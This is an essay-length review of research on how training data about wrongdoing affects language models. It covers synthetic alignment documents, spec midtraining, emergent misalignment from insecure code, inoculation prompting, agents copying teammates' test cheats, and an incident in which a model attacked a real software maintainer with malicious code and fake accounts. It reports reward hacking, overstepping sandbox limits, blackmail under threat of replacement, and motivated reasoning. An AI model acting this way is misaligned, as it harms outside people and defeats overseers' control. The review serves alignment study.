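Anthropic's instructions for the documents said never to show a real AI model acting against the constitution, in case the model learned that this was how it behaved. Some documents could criticise the constitution, and the stories could contain difficult people. Anthropic's success shows that a developer can improve a model's conduct without giving it more examples of AI wrongdoing. But the model had already learned from ordinary pretraining text, which includes plenty of science fiction about dangerous machines, so the result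 doesn't show that it could have done without such examples altogether.

The benefits lasted through later reinforcement learning, but the model didn't fully identify with the character in the documents. Its answers about what Claude thinks differed from its answers about what it thinks itself, and this was true even of Claude Opus 4.5.

Anthropic got these results by studying its own models with its own tests, and outsiders can't repeat the experiments exactly without its base models and training data. The company also has a commercial interest in showing that its models have become safer. But the report includes an embarrassing failure of the obvious method, and Kutasov and colleagues warn that their tests can't rule out harmful behaviour in situations they didn't cover.

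Some people doubt that made-up stories will keep working. *Alignment pretraining could backfire* argues that capable models could recognise the stories as fabrications, partly because nothing else in the corpus refers to them, and come to mistrust the developers who wrote them. One reply is that developers needn't deceive the model, since they could tell it that the stories are synthetic and what they are for. The reply also cites research in which the apparent reliability of a document's source made little difference to what models learned from it. But that research used current models, while the objection is about future ones that understand their own situation better.

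### Learning the reason before the examples

More than one reason can usually explain a set of examples of good behaviour. A child who sees her father return a lost wallet might conclude that people should be honest, or that they should avoid trouble with the police. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) tried to resolve this ambiguity by teaching models the reasons first. They trained base models on many synthetic documents discussing a model spec, which is a document, like Claude's constitution, that sets out how a model should behave. They then fine-tuned the models on examples of that behaviour.

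In a demonstration of the method, one copy of a small model was trained on documents that explained an assistant's cheese preferences by a commitment to affordability. Another copy was trained on documents that explained the same preferences by a fondness for America. Both copies were then trained on the same conversations, in which the assistant expressed these preferences, such as preferring cream cheese to Brie. Afterwards, the first copy preferred cheaper options in art, fashion and transport, while the second took more pro-American positions on politics.

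Li and colleagues then wrote a spec on a more serious subject, self-preservation. In it, they explained how fear of being shut down can distort judgement and why a model with limited knowledge shouldn't assume that the end justifies the means. Some of the spec drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. The fine-tuning examples were simple conversations, but in the tests the model acted as a company's email agent that discovers it may be replaced, a setup similar to Anthropic's blackmail test.

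With both stages of training, the rate of harmful actions fell from 68% to 5% in one model with 32 billion parameters and from 54% to 7% in another. Training only on conversations that included the assistant's private reasoning left the rates at 48% and 14%, and training only on the documents also fell well short of the combined result. But with enough conversations that included reasoning, the second model did about as well without the documents, so the main advantage of training on the reasons first may be that the model needs fewer examples.

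They also compared three specs with the same five rules. One gave only the rules, another explained the reasons for them, and the third added more detailed rules until it was as long as the second. Both longer specs led to better behaviour than the bare rules. Reasons had a particular advantage over extra rules in stopping models from twisting a safety rule to justify a harmful act. In one model, this happened in 20% of cases with the bare rules, 12% with extra rules and 2% with reasons. In the other, the figures were 6%, 2% and 0%.

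This is better evidence that teaching reasons helps than Anthropic's comparison of examples, because the researchers kept the core rules and the amount of training the same. It also suggests that detailed rules can provide part of the benefit. A model trained only on "don't take other people's toys" may generate an argument that a particular toy doesn't count. It could learn to avoid this from an explanation of how taking a toy affects its owner, or from a longer list of what counts as taking.

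### Reciting a rule and following it

Models can also learn to recite a rule without following it. Google DeepMind used similar methods on Gemini 3 Flash and reports in *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* that models trained on early versions of its documents could describe the desired traits but didn't reliably show them in conversation. In the end, training on documents improved behaviour on most of the tests, while training on example conversations improved it on all of them.

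In many of their early documents, someone criticises Gemini for an action and then realises that Gemini was right. The researchers think this plot sent the model a confusing message, and they told the writing program to avoid it. One set of example conversations was meant to teach the model to ask for clarification when a request was unclear. Every example was reasonable, but the model learned to ask without learning when to do so, and it asked for clarification about everything, even "What is 1+1?"

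In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) examined what happens when later examples conflict with the earlier documents. They invented a world in which AI clerks assign crews to trading voyages. They trained some models on documents about clerks who follow a charter that shares work fairly among qualified crews, and others on documents about clerks who always choose the cheapest crew. They then trained the models to do the job using 8,192 examples in which the fair choice was also the cheapest, so the examples didn't show which reason was right.

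When fairness and cost later favored different crews, a model with 110 billion parameters trained on 190 million tokens of documents about the charter made the fair choice 90% of the time. The documents had settled the ambiguity, much as they did with cheese. But when the researchers replaced 164 of the examples (2%) with ones where the clerk chose a cheaper crew against the charter, the fair choice fell to 13%. In conversation, the model still described the charter accurately and endorsed it about as often as before, so a developer who only asked about its values would have missed the change.

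The effect also worked in the other direction. A model trained on text about cheap clerks chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time, and this fell to 46% after 2% of its examples showed a clerk paying more to follow the charter. So the models weren't especially prone to greedy choices. They seem to have treated a clear example of the job as far better evidence of what to do than any amount of description.

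Baines and colleagues then left two of the charter's seven rules out of the examples. Even when all the examples followed the charter, the largest model applied the missing rules only 53% of the time after reading about them, compared with 19% for a similar model that hadn't read about them. The benefit shrank when the researchers also replaced the documents' worked examples of those two rules with general descriptions. The documents therefore worked least well in situations that nobody had demonstrated, which is where developers hope they will teach models how to act.

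Assigning crews is very different from blackmail, and a charter about whose turn it is gives a model little reason to follow it. Li and colleagues' specs explained why the rules mattered, which may have made the rules harder to override. Baines and colleagues also trained most versions only once, and they acknowledge that the leading companies probably have better methods. But real training data is likely to contain some examples that reward the wrong thing, and 2% is a small share.

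Reinforcement learning caused a similar problem even without conflicting examples. When the researchers used it to train another model and let that model reason before answering, it often discussed the charter, sometimes quoting phrases it had seen only in the documents, and then chose the cheapest crew anyway.

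## Experiments in which models produce, see or are warned about wrongdoing

The bad examples in Baines and colleagues' experiment changed how their models did one job. In other experiments, a narrow set of bad examples has made models behave badly on subjects the examples didn't cover. These examples are the assistant's own answers, so training on them makes the model more likely to do wrong in its own role and is closer to committing a wrong than to reading about one.

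### Insecure code and bad career advice

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models on answers in which an assistant writes code with security flaws. According to *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025), the models then behaved worse on subjects unrelated to programming and promoted anti-human views more often. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

Betley and colleagues also trained models on insecure code with an explanation that it was for educational purposes, and these models did not become broadly misaligned. An assistant that gives a computer security teacher flawed code to show a class is being helpful, but one that puts the same flaw in a customer's website without saying so is harming the customer. Since both experiments used flawed code, the code alone can't have caused the broad change. The models seem to have learned from what the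 code implied about the assistant that wrote it.

Training on bad advice has the same effect. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, trained a model with seven billion parameters on about 5,900 examples of bad career advice. They then asked it 44 questions ten times each, covering everyday relationships, its view of the world, and safety. A second model judged about 45% of the answers to be misaligned, whereas the original model very rarely gives misaligned answers. Some of the questions asked for advice, so they somewhat resembled the training examples.

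A model can also discover bad behaviour by itself. Reward hacking means earning a good score by exploiting flaws in the grading, for instance by writing a program that recognises a test and prints the expected answer. Paulo and colleagues cite MacDiarmid and colleagues' *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025) as evidence that training on reward hacking also leads to harmful answers in unrelated contexts. So even if a developer deleted every account of cheating from the corpus, the model could still become misaligned if it discovered cheating during reinforcement learning and was rewarded for it.

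Tan and colleagues got some misalignment even from harmless examples, which a filter for harmful content isn't designed to remove. They trained a model on answers that expressed unpopular tastes in art, books and music, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos, and it sometimes gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions. Training on popular tastes didn't have this effect.

### Why a narrow fault spreads

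Every example of insecure code answers a request for code, so the examples fit a narrow rule (write bad code) and a broad one (be a bad assistant) equally well. Which rule the model adopts depends on which is easier to learn. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (Dixit, 2026) cites Soligo and colleagues (2026), who found that the broad rule is more efficient to learn and more stable. The narrow rule is presumably harder because the model also has to learn to limit the bad behaviour to code.

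Another explanation, which Paulo and colleagues attribute to Wang and colleagues (2026), is that the bad examples strengthen a harmful persona the model learned earlier in training. Changing the internal features associated with an "evil" persona can raise or lower misalignment but doesn't eliminate it. Models also generalise this way from harmless examples. A model fine-tuned on facts from a particular century may later reason as if it lived then.

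If the persona account is right, villains in the pretraining text contribute to emergent misalignment, because fine-tuning brings out a character that the model has already learned. Filtering villains out might not prevent this, because a model could probably construct one from other things it has learned. In Tice and colleagues' experiment, adding good AI characters to the pretraining text gave no protection against emergent misalignment.

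The recorder solos are also hard to explain this way, since enjoying them isn't especially typical of a villain. Tan and colleagues suggest that the model detected some malice in the answers, but it may only have learned that it was no longer playing the usual assistant.

### Asking for the bad behaviour during training

If a bad answer does damage because of what it implies about the assistant, a developer could limit the damage by giving the assistant another reason for the answer. Tan and colleagues tried this, as did Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) in a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*. They left the bad answers unchanged in the training examples but added an instruction asking for the bad behaviour, then removed that instruction when using the model after training.

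Tan and colleagues first tested the method on harmless habits. A model trained on mathematics answers written in Spanish, all in capital letters, normally learns both habits. When they added "You always speak in Spanish" to every training example, the model often used capitals but answered in English. In another test, half the training answers were in Spanish and half in French, and the trained model used Spanish about 60% of the time. When they added the instruction to the Spanish half, the trained model reliably answered in French.

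Adding the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training examples greatly reduced the emergent misalignment that came from training on insecure code, reward hacking and unpopular tastes. The instruction's meaning mattered, because a similar-looking one that said only that users often ask the model for code did not work.

Tan and colleagues think the instruction makes the bad answer more likely under the model, so that training on it has less effect. Training changes a model more when the model gave the actual next token a low probability *p*, because the push to raise the token's score is proportional to 1 − *p*. Suppose a model gives a flawed piece of code a probability of 0.02 after an ordinary request, but 0.7 after an instruction to be malicious. The push is then 0.98 without the instruction and 0.3 with it. Because the push is weaker with the instruction, the example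 should do less to change how the model behaves when nobody has asked for malice.

Wichers and colleagues found some support for this explanation. They trained models on examples of four kinds of bad behaviour:

- writing programs that pass only the test provided
- telling users that their answers to mathematics problems are right, whether or not they are
- writing abusive replies on Reddit
- rating restaurant reviews more highly because they mention the ambiance

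In four of the five cases tested, instructions that drew out more of the behaviour before training also did more to prevent the model from learning it, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.90. The exception was cheating at programming, where none of the instructions made the model cheat before training, yet they reduced the cheating it later learned.

In that fifth case, the model was trained only on programs that cheated, but with the two best instructions it wrote more correct programs after training than before. It had probably learned useful skills from the examples, such as writing working code and following instructions, without learning to cheat. This is a way to benefit from bad examples with less harm, but correct examples would have taught the same skills.

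An instruction also has to mean something to the model. Tan and colleagues trained a model to speak Spanish when told "You are Bob", and afterwards that sentence worked about as well as "You always speak in Spanish" in the same procedure. In a matching test, "You are Alice" meant using capitals, and it worked less well. Similarly, "you are malicious" would probably do little for a model that had never learned what malice is. So a model may need to learn to recognise wrongdoing, presumably in pretraining, before developers can use a description of it to limit the effects of bad examples.

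Inoculation has several weaknesses. Tan and colleagues' models still wrote insecure code without being asked, because the instruction had described general malice rather than the flaw in the code. Simple instructions about code security could also bring back some of the broader misalignment. Two of the six models Wichers and colleagues tested became more willing to misbehave on request, and one of these also complied more often with harmful requests in general.

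The effect also depends on the exact wording. The instruction "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced false agreement, but replacing "behave" with "respond" made it much less effective. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that such instructions often fail to draw out the bad behaviour, perhaps because the model refuses to follow them.

### Flawed code marked "do not use"

Warnings in manuals and textbooks usually condemn a bad example rather than ask for it. *Learning from Negative Examples* (Enkhbayar, 2025) tested whether such warnings stop a model from learning the example. Enkhbayar fine-tuned copies of Llama 3.2, a three-billion-parameter model, on different kinds of text about insecure code, mixed with clean code. The copies then wrote programs for tasks such as querying a database or checking a user's identity.

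| Text used in fine-tuning | Answers with flawed code | Answers with a copied warning |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 16.7% | 0% |
| Flawed code, presented as correct | 83.3% | 0% |
| Flawed code marked "do not use" | 76.7% | 100% |
| Prose descriptions of the flaws | 33.3% | 12% |
| Mentions in fiction or news | 23.3% | 0% |
| Secure code only | 10.0% | 0% |

The warnings had little or no effect on how often the model wrote flawed code. The model had apparently learned that flawed code comes after "do not use", and every answer copied the warning, which made flawed code the likely continuation.

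The experiment was very small. The rates for flawed code are all multiples of one thirtieth, which suggests about 30 answers for each kind of text. With so few answers, the true effect of the warnings could be anywhere from a 27-point reduction in the percentage of flawed code to an increase of about 14 points. The increase from 16.7% to 33.3% after prose descriptions could also be due to chance. The increase to 76.7% after examples with warnings is much too large to be due to chance, so those examples clearly taught this model to write flawed code. Larger models may understand warnings better.

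Insecure code with a copied warning is unhelpful, but it does less harm than insecure code without one. The model had apparently learned which sort of code goes with the warning, which is a crude form of recognition. A developer could discard answers that contain the warning, much as Maini and colleagues used their tag for unsafe content.

Enkhbayar explains the failure differently, arguing that models don't separate describing a flaw from committing it. In another small model, some of the same internal features were active whether or not a warning accompanied the flawed code. But the outputs with and without warnings contained similar code, and the most prominent feature seems to track code execution, so one would expect it to be active in both. A model could represent the code the same way in both cases and still represent the warning separately.

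Instructions to write secure code or act as a security expert did not help afterwards. Telling the model that its training might be compromised reduced flawed code to zero, although Enkhbayar thinks this warning might also make a model refuse too much.

These results are compatible with Betley and colleagues' control, in which an educational purpose made insecure code much less damaging, because the two experiments measured different things. Betley and colleagues found that the models didn't become broadly misaligned, while Enkhbayar counted flawed programs and didn't test the model's character. A stated context may keep a model from generalizing from insecure code to a malicious character without preventing it from learning to write the code. Tan and colleagues' inoculated models showed this pattern.

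Where the context appears may also matter. In inoculation, the context is part of the request, and developers can remove it. Enkhbayar's model learned to write the warning itself, so it could recreate the context in which flawed code belonged.

The result is also consistent with the success of rewritten harmful text in pretraining, because those rewrites explained the harm, while Enkhbayar's examples attached a label and then showed the flawed code in full. A fairer comparison would train the model on examples that describe the flaw and then correct it, so that it learns to follow the warning with secure code.

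### Copying a teammate's cheat

Examples can also affect a model outside training, because AI agents (models that carry out tasks with tools) may see each other's work while they do a job. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems in which one test was wrong, so every correct program failed it. The instructions forbade writing code to fit particular tests and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent cheated by making the faulty test pass anyway.

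Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. In teams with a shared record of earlier work, 94% of the agents that saw an accepted cheat cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Most of the experiments used one model, GPT-5.6 Luna.

Seeing the cheat explains only part of the jump from 7% to 94%, because Vaid also told the agents in teams that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. When Vaid told agents working alone the same thing, 30 of 68 cheated. Agents in teams that had an empty record and weren't told this cheated in 4 of 68 cases. The best comparison comes from a later experiment that varied the number of accepted cheats in the record. Adding one accepted cheat to a record that had none increased cheating from 44% to 96% in the same model, from 9% to 86% in GPT-4.1, and from 17% to 58% in GPT-5.6 Terra.

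The one Anthropic model in the study, Claude Opus 5.5, never cheated. It reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. Seeing a bad example therefore doesn't lead every model to cheat, and differences in training may partly explain why.

Rejecting the cheat only partly prevented copying. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who then saw a cheat in the record cheated themselves. That is far below 94% but far above the 6% (4 of 68) for agents who saw an empty record without the sentence about acceptance. In another experiment, copying fell from 96% to 68% when a note said that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater.

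Vaid suggests that agents copy cheats because they take acceptance as permission and because the record shows them a method. The experiments support both explanations. Agents copied the same cheat much more often when the record marked it as accepted, but even a rejected cheat showed them how to pass a test that honest programs had failed. Similarly, Bandura's children learned the attack even when they saw the attacker punished.

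Objections from honest agents helped more, if they came early enough. When the record didn't show whether a cheat had succeeded, one warning in the team's chat reduced cheating from 54 of 84 agents to 18. When the record showed that the system had accepted the cheat, 82% still cheated after a warning. In a team where nobody's work carried a label, two warnings reduced cheating from 61 of 80 agents to 2.

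These agents had fixed parameters, so what they saw did not permanently change them. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a new problem later in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those whose first record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others, but on the next problem all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

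The habit could last longer if developers later trained a model on records of cheating that had been accepted. Vaid leaves this open, but the fine-tuning experiments suggest that such training would be risky.

### Calling an attack harmful and carrying it out

Vaid's agents broke a rule against cheating that was in their instructions. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, investigated a more serious gap between what a model could say about an act and what it did. In July 2026, AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a cybersecurity exercise in a simulated network. The model had internet access and some of its usual safeguards were off, as Anthropic explains in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In nine of 43 runs, it went beyond the exercise and affected real people or organisations.

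In the worst case, the model tried to get malicious code into a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. According to *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026), this did no real-world harm.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the episode in simulation. Models often rely on a written summary of their earlier work during long tasks. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and inserted up to 16 pieces of information suggesting that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. They then either let the model continue its task or asked it about the situation.

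After an average of about four additions, the model usually said, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise. But even with all 16 additions, it attacked in every sample when it carried on with the task. Adding a section that told it not to attack prevented the attack in 22 of 25 samples. So a direct order affected the model's behavior much more than evidence of the harm that made the attack wrong.

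Six of the seven models in this comparison often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that an attack would harm real people. The exception was Claude Opus 5.5, which may have behaved well partly because it suspected a test. The result also depends on the question asked. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap between what models said and what they did was clear in three models.

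The models' failure was only partly like that of the younger children in the sticker study, because the models often didn't consider the harm while they were working, even though they could judge the attack when asked about it. Depending on the model, their private reasoning mentioned possible harm to real people in only 11 to 57% of the attacks.

When Mythos 5 did consider whether the maintainer was real, it often relied on bad arguments. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file for AI coding assistants, although many human programmers use such files. Every clearly bad argument that Järviniemi and colleagues found, in any model, supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have made the attack acceptable. They call this "motivated reasoning" and think the motive was probably to finish the task.

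They also tested eight models on 100 other simulated exercises. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise in 60% of runs, and GPT-6 Astra in 32%. The other six did so in 8% of runs or fewer, and two of them never did. When Mythos 5 held back, it mostly cited practical obstacles, so it might have attacked more often if attacking had been easier. Newer Anthropic models did much better, but they also suspected more often that their alignment was being tested. GPT-6 Astra usually concluded that the results of its actions were fabricated, which makes its 32% rate hard to interpret.

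More text explaining that such attacks are wrong would probably not have helped much, because the model could already say that they were wrong. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that its alignment training carried over less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions, but they did not have the information about its training that they needed to check this.

### Deleting the harmful acts

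Agents increasingly learn from records of other agents' work, so a developer might delete anything harmful from those records. Dixit tested this with about 1,000 invented records of agents using tools, written by Gemini 2.5 Flash. Some steps were harmful, such as shutting down another agent's program or using resources without permission. Dixit fine-tuned copies of Llama 3.3 70B on different versions of the records, then put them in a scenario where they could leak confidential information.

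| Records used in fine-tuning | Runs in which the model leaked information |
|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 4.6% |
| Records with harmful steps | 24.9% |
| The same records with harmful steps deleted | 24.6% |
| Records written as harmless from the start | 15.5% |
| A public collection of tool-use examples | 7.3% |

Deleting the harmful steps made almost no difference. Dixit concludes that the tendency was spread through the rest of each record, perhaps in the choice of tools or the order in which the agent used them. The tool names contained no obvious sign of bad intentions. Deletion may also leave gaps in the record, where the agent gathers information for no apparent reason and then moves on.

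The harmless records also increased leaking, so the bad steps were not its only cause. The leak rate was 11.0% when Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the harmless records and 15.5% when Gemini wrote them.

Dixit tested only one model and measured leaking with a single version of the scenario. Blackmail stayed below 3% with every set of records, and the fine-tuned models showed no scheming on a separate set of tests. Even so, the result suggests that removing the visible wrongs from a record may not make it safe.

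A developer might instead look for the examples that do the most damage. Paulo and colleagues estimated the influence of each piece of bad career advice by how closely the change it would make to the model's parameters matched the change that would make misaligned answers more likely. They then removed a fifth of the examples at a time and retrained the model.

Removing a random fifth of the training examples hardly affected the 45% misalignment rate. Removing the most influential fifth reduced it to about 40%, while removing the least influential fifth increased it to almost 55%. The choice of examples made a larger difference when training used only 5% of them, or about 300, with rates ranging from 20% to 60%.

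A program that rates the harmfulness of text was worse at finding the influential examples. Removing the fifth of the examples that it rated most harmful made no significant difference, so the worst-looking advice wasn't necessarily the most damaging. The most influential examples also differed between models, so a list made for one model may not work well for another. Even a good ranking is of limited use when most of the remaining examples are bad too, since removing the most influential fifth still left a rate of 40%.

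Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, tested whether anyone could predict such problems by reading the training data beforehand. They fine-tuned 17 models on up to 32 datasets and checked for 16 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception and flattery. Leading models that made predictions directly from samples of the data did poorly. On a test where random guessing would score 50%, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 48.8% and Claude Fable 5 scored 51.0%.

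A more elaborate method scored 69.7%. In it, an AI system reads the data and rates how strongly and how broadly the data encourages misbehaviour. A simple formula then combines those ratings with how common each kind of misbehaviour is and how the model behaved before training.

Data can pass screening and still make a model misaligned. Chen and colleagues used their method to remove suspicious examples from UltraChat, a real collection of conversations for post-training. Models trained on the remaining data usually did better on multiple-choice questions about misbehaviour, but it wasn't clear that they behaved better in open conversation. For now, to find out what a set of examples will teach a model, a developer has to train one on it and test the result.

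## Where the comparison between children and language models holds and fails

Researchers can try out a training method on a copy of a language model first, which parents can't do with a child. Many of these researchers still borrow ideas from child-rearing.

### Who compares models to children

Maini and colleagues say they took inspiration from how people learn. Children start out in supervised places such as homes and classrooms, where adults introduce subjects like violence and injustice along with explanations. Maini and colleagues describe their data as following the same order, with safe text first, then harmful subjects rewritten as lessons, then refusals, which they compare to teaching children to avoid bad influences. But Sam and colleagues point out that the earlier experiments used all this material from the start of training, so the models weren't trained in that order.

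Sam and colleagues did vary the order of the training data, and they argued from human learning that people usually learn language and arithmetic before they learn about wars and tragedies. School lessons follow that order, but infants hit people long before they can count. The comparison is therefore a better argument for postponing descriptions of atrocities than for excluding all wrongdoing from the first stage of training.

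*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii et al., 2026) concludes that developers should raise a model with its values from the first token of training. The psychologist Alison Gopnik suggests looking to caregivers for help in making an AI's goals match ours. *Raising AI by Lowering Expectations*, a book review on an internet forum, treats AI as more like a child to raise than an enemy to contain.

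Scott Viteri argues in *Nature < Nurture for AIs* that training matters more than hardware or architecture for a sufficiently capable AI, so alignment researchers should try to be good parents. He expects competence to push very different minds towards similar values. Octopuses, for example, would have needed computers, factories and a world economy before they could invent modern AI. Building these would have taken cooperation on a huge scale, and Viteri thinks the octopuses would have ended up with fairly human values. He admits he hasn't shown that such cooperation amounts to human values, since a civilisation devoted to making paperclips might also cooperate very well. He also expects an AI to become smart before it becomes wise, which is why he thinks it needs parents.

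### The lever and the machinery

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, argued against this idea in 2008, before today's language models. He called the mistake the detached lever fallacy, after a television story about an alien ship that can fly through asteroids. A captain takes a lever from the ship's bridge and uses it to make his own ship do the same. In reality, the lever would do nothing without the machinery behind it. Yudkowsky thinks love and discipline are levers of this kind. They work on children because children evolved to respond to them, and they would do nothing for a lizard.

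He adds that responding to an upbringing takes more machinery than behaving the same way regardless. An animal that grows thick fur only in cold weather needs everything that a permanently furry animal needs, plus a way to detect cold. Similarly, it should be easier to build an AI that is always kind than one that becomes kind if it has loving parents, so programmers who can't build the always-kind AI can't build the other either.

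Steven Byrnes makes a similar objection in the comments on Viteri's essay. He describes a chess program that wanders around a family's house until it finds a chessboard, then plays against itself for ten years. It shares a home with the family's children but learns only chess. Viteri replies that programmers do have to supply something, but that they can do so with little intervention, by shaping how the AI interacts with its surroundings.

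Today's models fit Yudkowsky's argument less well than the AI he had in mind. He thought that an AI wouldn't resent its makers unless they deliberately programmed it to. But *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) reports that some Gemini models express extreme distress when they struggle with difficult coding tasks, though the distress doesn't seem to help them. The models probably learned this from human text. Training on text can evidently build some of the machinery behind human reactions, or at least enough to imitate them. Yudkowsky is still right that a method's success with children doesn't guarantee that it will work on something built differently.

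### A victim's tears and a prediction error

When a child grabs another child's toy truck, he hears her cry and sees the teacher's angry face. A language model pretrained on a story about this only has to predict words such as "cried". The correction for each word depends on the probability the model gave it, so "cried" counts no more than an equally improbable word in a bus timetable, even though it describes a child's distress.

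Descriptions of how victims and bystanders respond to a wrong matter more for a model than for a child. A child who hits someone can see the victim even if every adult stays silent, but a model that reads about a wrong learns about the victim only if the writer mentions her or if it can infer the missing information from other text.

A model has to learn a lot about distress to predict what people write about it, and it reads more victims' accounts than any child could hear. A defender of the comparison could cite this, but a learner can predict distress without minding it. One commenter on Viteri's essay imagines an AI that learns only by predicting a loving mother's speech. When she begins "How are", it finishes her question instead of answering it. If it had an internal hunger signal, it would learn to ignore the signal, because its own hunger wouldn't help it predict what she says. By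 the same reasoning, pretraining alone doesn't give a model any reason to stop when someone cries.

### Reading as practice in writing

A language model learns from a threatening letter by predicting each word, which is also how it would write one, whereas a child can hear a threat without rehearsing it. The models trained on 4chan were more abusive until researchers intervened, and a small model that read flawed code marked "do not use" went on to write flawed code. Children also copy what they see, as they did in Bandura's experiments, but nobody trains them by scoring how well they could continue an insult.

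Developers can partly separate reading from practice by having a model process chosen words without training it to predict them. Minder and colleagues did this with one model near the end of pretraining. They had it reprocess harmful documents, but trained it to predict only short moral comments about them. Similarly, a teacher might ask a child what was wrong with the wolf's behaviour instead of having the child recite the wolf's lines.

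The model had already trained on the same documents in the ordinary way, so this test was confounded. A more informative test would train a model that encountered harmful text only as something to comment on. If that model recognised wrongdoing as well as other models but was less able to commit it, developers could keep much of the benefit of exposure with less risk.

### Four centuries of reading

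Minder and colleagues classed 27.6 billion tokens, or 5.5% of their 500-billion-token corpus, as harmful. If a token averages three quarters of a word, someone who read 250 words a minute for eight hours a day would need more than 450 years to read the harmful part. The classifier flagged whole documents, so many of the words in them are probably harmless. But even a filter that removed 99% of the flagged text would leave more than four years of reading.

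A parent can consider never telling a child about torture, but a developer who trains a model on anything like the web can realistically choose only how much of such material to include and what context to give it. However, the model's exposure, though enormous, is limited to text, and even centuries of reading about cruelty may not be equivalent to suffering it once.

Minder and colleagues tested adding comments to harmful training text. They had another model write short first-person comments on all the harmful documents and on an equal amount of harmless text, judging the text against a written constitution. A marker before each comment signalled a change of speaker. The model being trained saw what the world is like in the documents and what the assistant values in the comments. The comments added only 0.55% to the training text.

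A model trained with comments from the start of pretraining followed the constitution and resisted manipulation better than a model trained on the raw corpus or one that learned nothing from the harmful documents. Comments on harmless text may explain some of the improvement, so this doesn't prove that the harmful documents helped. But it suggests that a developer can get a better-behaved model by leaving in a large amount of harmful text than by removing it.

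The timing of the comments also mattered. Minder and colleagues tested models on moral dilemmas that the comments hadn't targeted, and found that starting the comments at the beginning of training reduced risky choices more than adding them only at the end. The difference was about 4 percentage points in a model with 1.7 billion parameters and 19 points in one with 3 billion, which also trained on five times as much text. Late comments were enough, however, for resisting manipulation. Sam and colleagues often got the safest models from a delayed start. The two sets of results may be compatible, because Sam and colleagues measured compliance with harmful requests and Minder and colleagues didn't try starting a fifth of the way through.

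### One child and many characters

What Ben hears and does shapes one character, his own, whereas a language model learns to write as anybody in its corpus, including bullies, their victims and the teachers who separate them. According to the persona account set out by Marks and colleagues, post-training then selects and refines one of these characters, the Assistant, which users talk to.

On this account, developers can predict what an example will teach by asking what sort of character would give this answer to this request, because training on the example should make the Assistant more like that character. This would explain why training on insecure code made models behave worse in general, but not when the code had an innocent purpose. Marks and colleagues compare this to raising children, who learn to bully if adults praise them for bullying but learn to act if adults praise them for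 playing a bully in the school play.

The same reasoning explains why it matters who is speaking in a text and what attitude they take. If a blackmailer posts his letter online as a boast, a model can learn how blackmailers write. If a judge quotes the letter in a ruling, the model can also learn how judges write about blackmail. Neither text has much to do with AI assistants, so neither should change the Assistant much. A story in which an AI sends the letter is more dangerous, because the Assistant is an AI too.

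Marks and colleagues give an example of this danger. They started Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with words about not revealing its secret goal, and the model completed the sentence with "making paperclips". The AI in stories about AI takeover often has this goal, and it is hard to see how post-training could have rewarded it.

The account also gives developers a reason not to teach a model convenient lies. Suppose a developer wants a model to keep its instructions confidential. Training it to say that it doesn't know them should make the Assistant more willing to lie about other things, while training it to say that it can't share them should not. Parents take a similar risk when they ask a child to tell callers that nobody else is home.

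Marks and colleagues don't know how much of a model's behaviour the account explains. In one experiment, a user's message described a coin toss that would decide whether the model solved a probability problem or planned how to poison a city's water supply. The model had to continue the user's message, so it wasn't writing as the Assistant. Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued with the result that led to the probability problem 88% of the time, and with the other result 1% of the time. Across many versions of this test, its base model typically gave the two results about equal odds. Post-training had apparently changed more than how the model plays the Assistant.

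### Characters that resemble the assistant

Most characters in a corpus are people, and they can influence the Assistant too. *Story Imprinting* (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories in which one person asks another for advice. In 100 of them, the person asking becomes insulting, and the adviser responds with subtly harmful advice in a friendly tone. Afterwards, the model gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations where the user turned rude and in none where the user stayed polite. A model trained only on the harmless stories did so in 0.9% of the rude conversations.

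None of the characters was an AI, and *Story Imprinting* suggests that the result may conflict with the persona account. In the training examples, an assistant wrote a story because a user had asked for one. One might expect such examples to teach the model only that the Assistant writes stories when asked, not that it shares a character's spite.

The researchers then gave helpful characters one harmless quirk and dismissive characters another. The model was more likely to adopt the quirk of the helpful characters, who resembled the Assistant more. When instructions made the model unhelpful and dismissive, it was more likely to adopt the dismissive characters' quirk.

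For a language model, the most harmful bad example may be a kind, competent character who does something spiteful, which a filter for obvious villains would miss. Plato might have expected something like this, since he worried most about stories of wicked gods.

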